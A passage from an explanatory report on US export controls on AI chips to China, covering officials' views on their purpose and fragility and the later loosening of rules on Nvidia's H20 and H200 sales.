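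Estevez never expected the controls to stop Chinese companies from improving, which weakens the common criticism that the controls failed because those companies kept improving. He says that by 2026 they still had to link together larger numbers of weaker chips, which costs more and uses more electricity. But if controls can only slow China down, imposing them late loses much of their benefit. China could buy the H800 for a year early on, when the American advantage in chips was most useful, and no later rule could take those chips back. On that reasoning, Estevez's modest view of export controls supports Buchanan's wish for stricter ones at the start, at least for chips, where Washington did not need to wait for anyone.

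### Rules that a successor could undo

BIS could tighten the controls quickly each year because it did so by regulation, without a vote in Congress, but a later administration could loosen them in the same way. When The Verge asked Sullivan whether his Situation Room exercise had included private companies' interests winning out over the government's, he admitted that the planners had never considered a rollback of the controls. He had expected Trump to keep them because Trump's first administration had started them. In January 2025, he told Bloomberg that he wasn't worried about the new president making deals with technology companies to relax the rules.

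Some of his colleagues were less confident, though only after they had left. Estevez says that he and others met at Stanford to review their work on AI, and that they considered loosening the controls one of the greatest risks. The policy had also depended on a small group of experts in one White House office. In 2025 Trump fired David Feith, whom he had appointed months earlier to head the NSC's technology directorate, and later closed the directorate.

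The reversal began with the H20, which the Trump administration restricted in 2025 and then, in August, agreed to let Nvidia sell to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Several former Biden officials say they would also have restricted the chip with more time. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, whose processing power is the same as the H100's and more than three times Biden's main limit. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) lists the terms: a 25 per cent charge, checks on customers, and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to American buyers. Sullivan and Estevez both say they would have refused the H200 sales. No H200s had reached China under this policy by late February 2026, because both governments were still working on their conditions. In November 2026 the administration tightened a different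 part of the system by restricting the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.
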